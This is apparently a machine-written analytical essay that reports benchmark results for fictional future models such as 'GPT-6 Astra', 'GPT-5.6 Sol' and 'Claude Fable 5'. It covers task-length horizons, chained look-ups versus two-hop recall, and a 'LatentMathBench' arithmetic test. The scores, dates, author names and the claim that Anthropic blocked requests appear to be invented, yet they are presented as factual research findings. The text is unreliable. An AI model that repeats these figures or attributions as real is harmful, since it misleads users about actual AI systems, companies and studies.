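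One reader objected that nothing in the data supports the assumption that Astra would score zero on tasks longer than two hours, since the fitted curve implies that it would complete a fair share of them. The reply was that the curve isn't informative when so many scores are near 100%, and that Astra does badly on some puzzles that take people only minutes, such as Sudoku, and would presumably fail longer versions. The reader agreed that Astra would score zero on some benchmarks, but did not accept that it would do so on every benchmark with tasks longer than two hours. A 60% success rate on new tasks of two to four hours would not have surprised the reader, who preferred to conclude that Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success doesn't fall steadily with task length, and that if it had one it would probably be above eight minutes.

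The reader's version seems the better summary. The upper limit of one hour comes mostly from the assumed zeros, while the lower limit hardly depends on them. It is 13 minutes without the hypothetical benchmarks and stays above six minutes in every variation. The length of task that Astra completes 80% of the time, a less common measure, is also more stable, at one minute without the hypothetical benchmarks and 1.5 minutes with them.

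Sixteen of the benchmarks gave usable individual horizons, ranging from 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage from an agent's actions. A single horizon for Astra therefore averages over abilities whose horizons differ by a factor of several hundred.

### Following links in a prompt and recalling facts

Scores on individual benchmarks are more useful here than the combined horizon because they show which abilities improved. The table lists some of the most relevant scores. Its last column compares the odds of success (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), since a gain of ten percentage points means more near 90% than near 50%.

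| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained look-ups | 63% | 100% | no errors left |
| ARC-AGI-1 (infer a visual rule from examples) | 28% | 92% | 30 |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 5.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 64% | 89% | 4.6 |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% | 1.9 |
| A-level questions (British school exams), text answers | 69% | 78% | 1.6 |
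| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.3 |

Astra improved most on tasks where the prompt contains all the necessary information and the model has to work through it in steps. On two such tasks not in the table, accuracy rose from 44% to 100% for a set of causal reasoning problems and from 59% to 99% for stories about a character's false beliefs. Astra improved much less on crosswords and school exams, which depend more on recall.

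The table suggests that recall improved less than step-by-step work on a prompt, but it isn't a clean test of that. Astra barely improved on Sudoku, even though the grid contains everything needed to solve it, perhaps because solving one involves trying out possibilities and going back. Crosswords are a poor test of memory because they also depend on spelling.

The chained look-ups are the task most easily mistaken for a two-hop test. A prompt might list links such as "F leads to K" and "K leads to B", then ask where two steps from F lead. Like a question about Tesla's age and the periodic table, it has a starting point, a middle answer and a final answer. But the model can find each link by matching text in the prompt, whereas it has to recall both Tesla facts from memory.

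A model can therefore be excellent at following chains of facts it is given and poor at joining facts from memory. Opus 4.5 followed every three-step chain when Greenblatt supplied the facts in tables, but joined fewer than 31% of pairs from memory. Astra's perfect score on chains of up to ten links doesn't show that it can recall two facts in a row, and GPT-5.5's 63% doesn't show that it would get 63% of two-hop questions right.

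None of the other benchmarks can substitute for the missing two-hop scores. A crossword clue usually has a one-word answer and no bridge entity. Some GPQA questions may require a model to recall one fact to find another, but they also involve calculation and are multiple choice, so the score can't show how often the model made both hops. Ward and colleagues say that their suite includes some factual recall and that their headline number measures reasoning only imperfectly.

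If the suite included two-hop questions, human time would be an awkward measure of their difficulty. Someone who knows both facts can name the element in a few seconds, but someone who doesn't know Tesla's age at death can't work it out with a calculator and paper, however long they have. The questions would probably count as very short tasks on which most models do badly, so they would lower horizons without revealing much about how long a model can reason.

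Adding them would still be worthwhile as a separate score, and it should take little effort, since Greenblatt is one of the study's authors.

### Long calculations with no facts to recall

LatentMathBench, a small public benchmark from September 2026, tests arithmetic that requires no factual recall. Each task gives starting values for up to four variables, such as a = 8 and b = 9, followed by a list of instructions like "b = b - d" and "c = c + b". The model must report the final value of one variable. Most instructions use results from earlier ones, so the tester can make the chain of calculations as long as needed. The score is the number of steps at which a model is right half the time.

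Its creator suppressed reasoning with the same kind of instruction that Subramani used and checked that every test used zero reasoning tokens. Astra's score was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4. The comparison covers only OpenAI's models. Anthropic blocked the requests to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, saying the requests appeared to break its rules against reverse engineering.

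The creator then found that these scores partly measured Astra's ability to predict the results of some long but simple tasks without carrying out every step. Some operations allow this because they discard information. For example, dividing a single-digit number by 8 and dropping the remainder always gives 0 or 1, and usually 0. When such a step comes near the end, a model can predict the result without computing most of the earlier steps.

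Two new versions of the benchmark use only operations that don't narrow the possible results in this way, so the model can't safely skip the earlier steps. One swaps the values of variables. The other uses addition, subtraction and "exclusive or", which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. Every model scored lower on the new versions, but Astra still led the others by a factor of roughly three.

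Astra's general advantage over Sol is much smaller than that. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra at 166 and Sol at 162 on the Epoch index. A later update raised Astra's score to 169, so the difference may be more than four points, but it is still small compared with the 35 points between GPT-4 and Sol.

The original LatentMathBench scores show nearly the reverse. If Astra managed four times as many steps as Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4, Sol managed only about 1.75 times as many as GPT-4. From GPT-4 to Sol, a little over three years, OpenAI's models gained 35 points on the index, while the number of steps they could calculate without writing less than doubled. That number then quadrupled in the roughly two months between the releases of Sol and Astra. These ratios come from the version of the benchmark that allowed tricks, and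 the corrected results don't include a separate figure for GPT-4, so the 1.75 is approximate.

Two-hop accuracy suggests a different history. Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% on two-hop questions almost a year before Astra, when OpenAI's models could calculate only slightly longer chains than GPT-4. Two-hop questions may not need a long chain of computation. A model could improve at them by storing facts in a form that more of its layers can use, which LatentMathBench wouldn't detect. Testing Gemini on LatentMathBench would show whether Google's models could already calculate longer chains as well.

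On tasks that require both long chains and stored facts, Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops and Sol two or three, which suggests a lead somewhat smaller than threefold. Limited recall might explain the smaller lead, but the estimates are too rough to distinguish a twofold lead from a threefold one.
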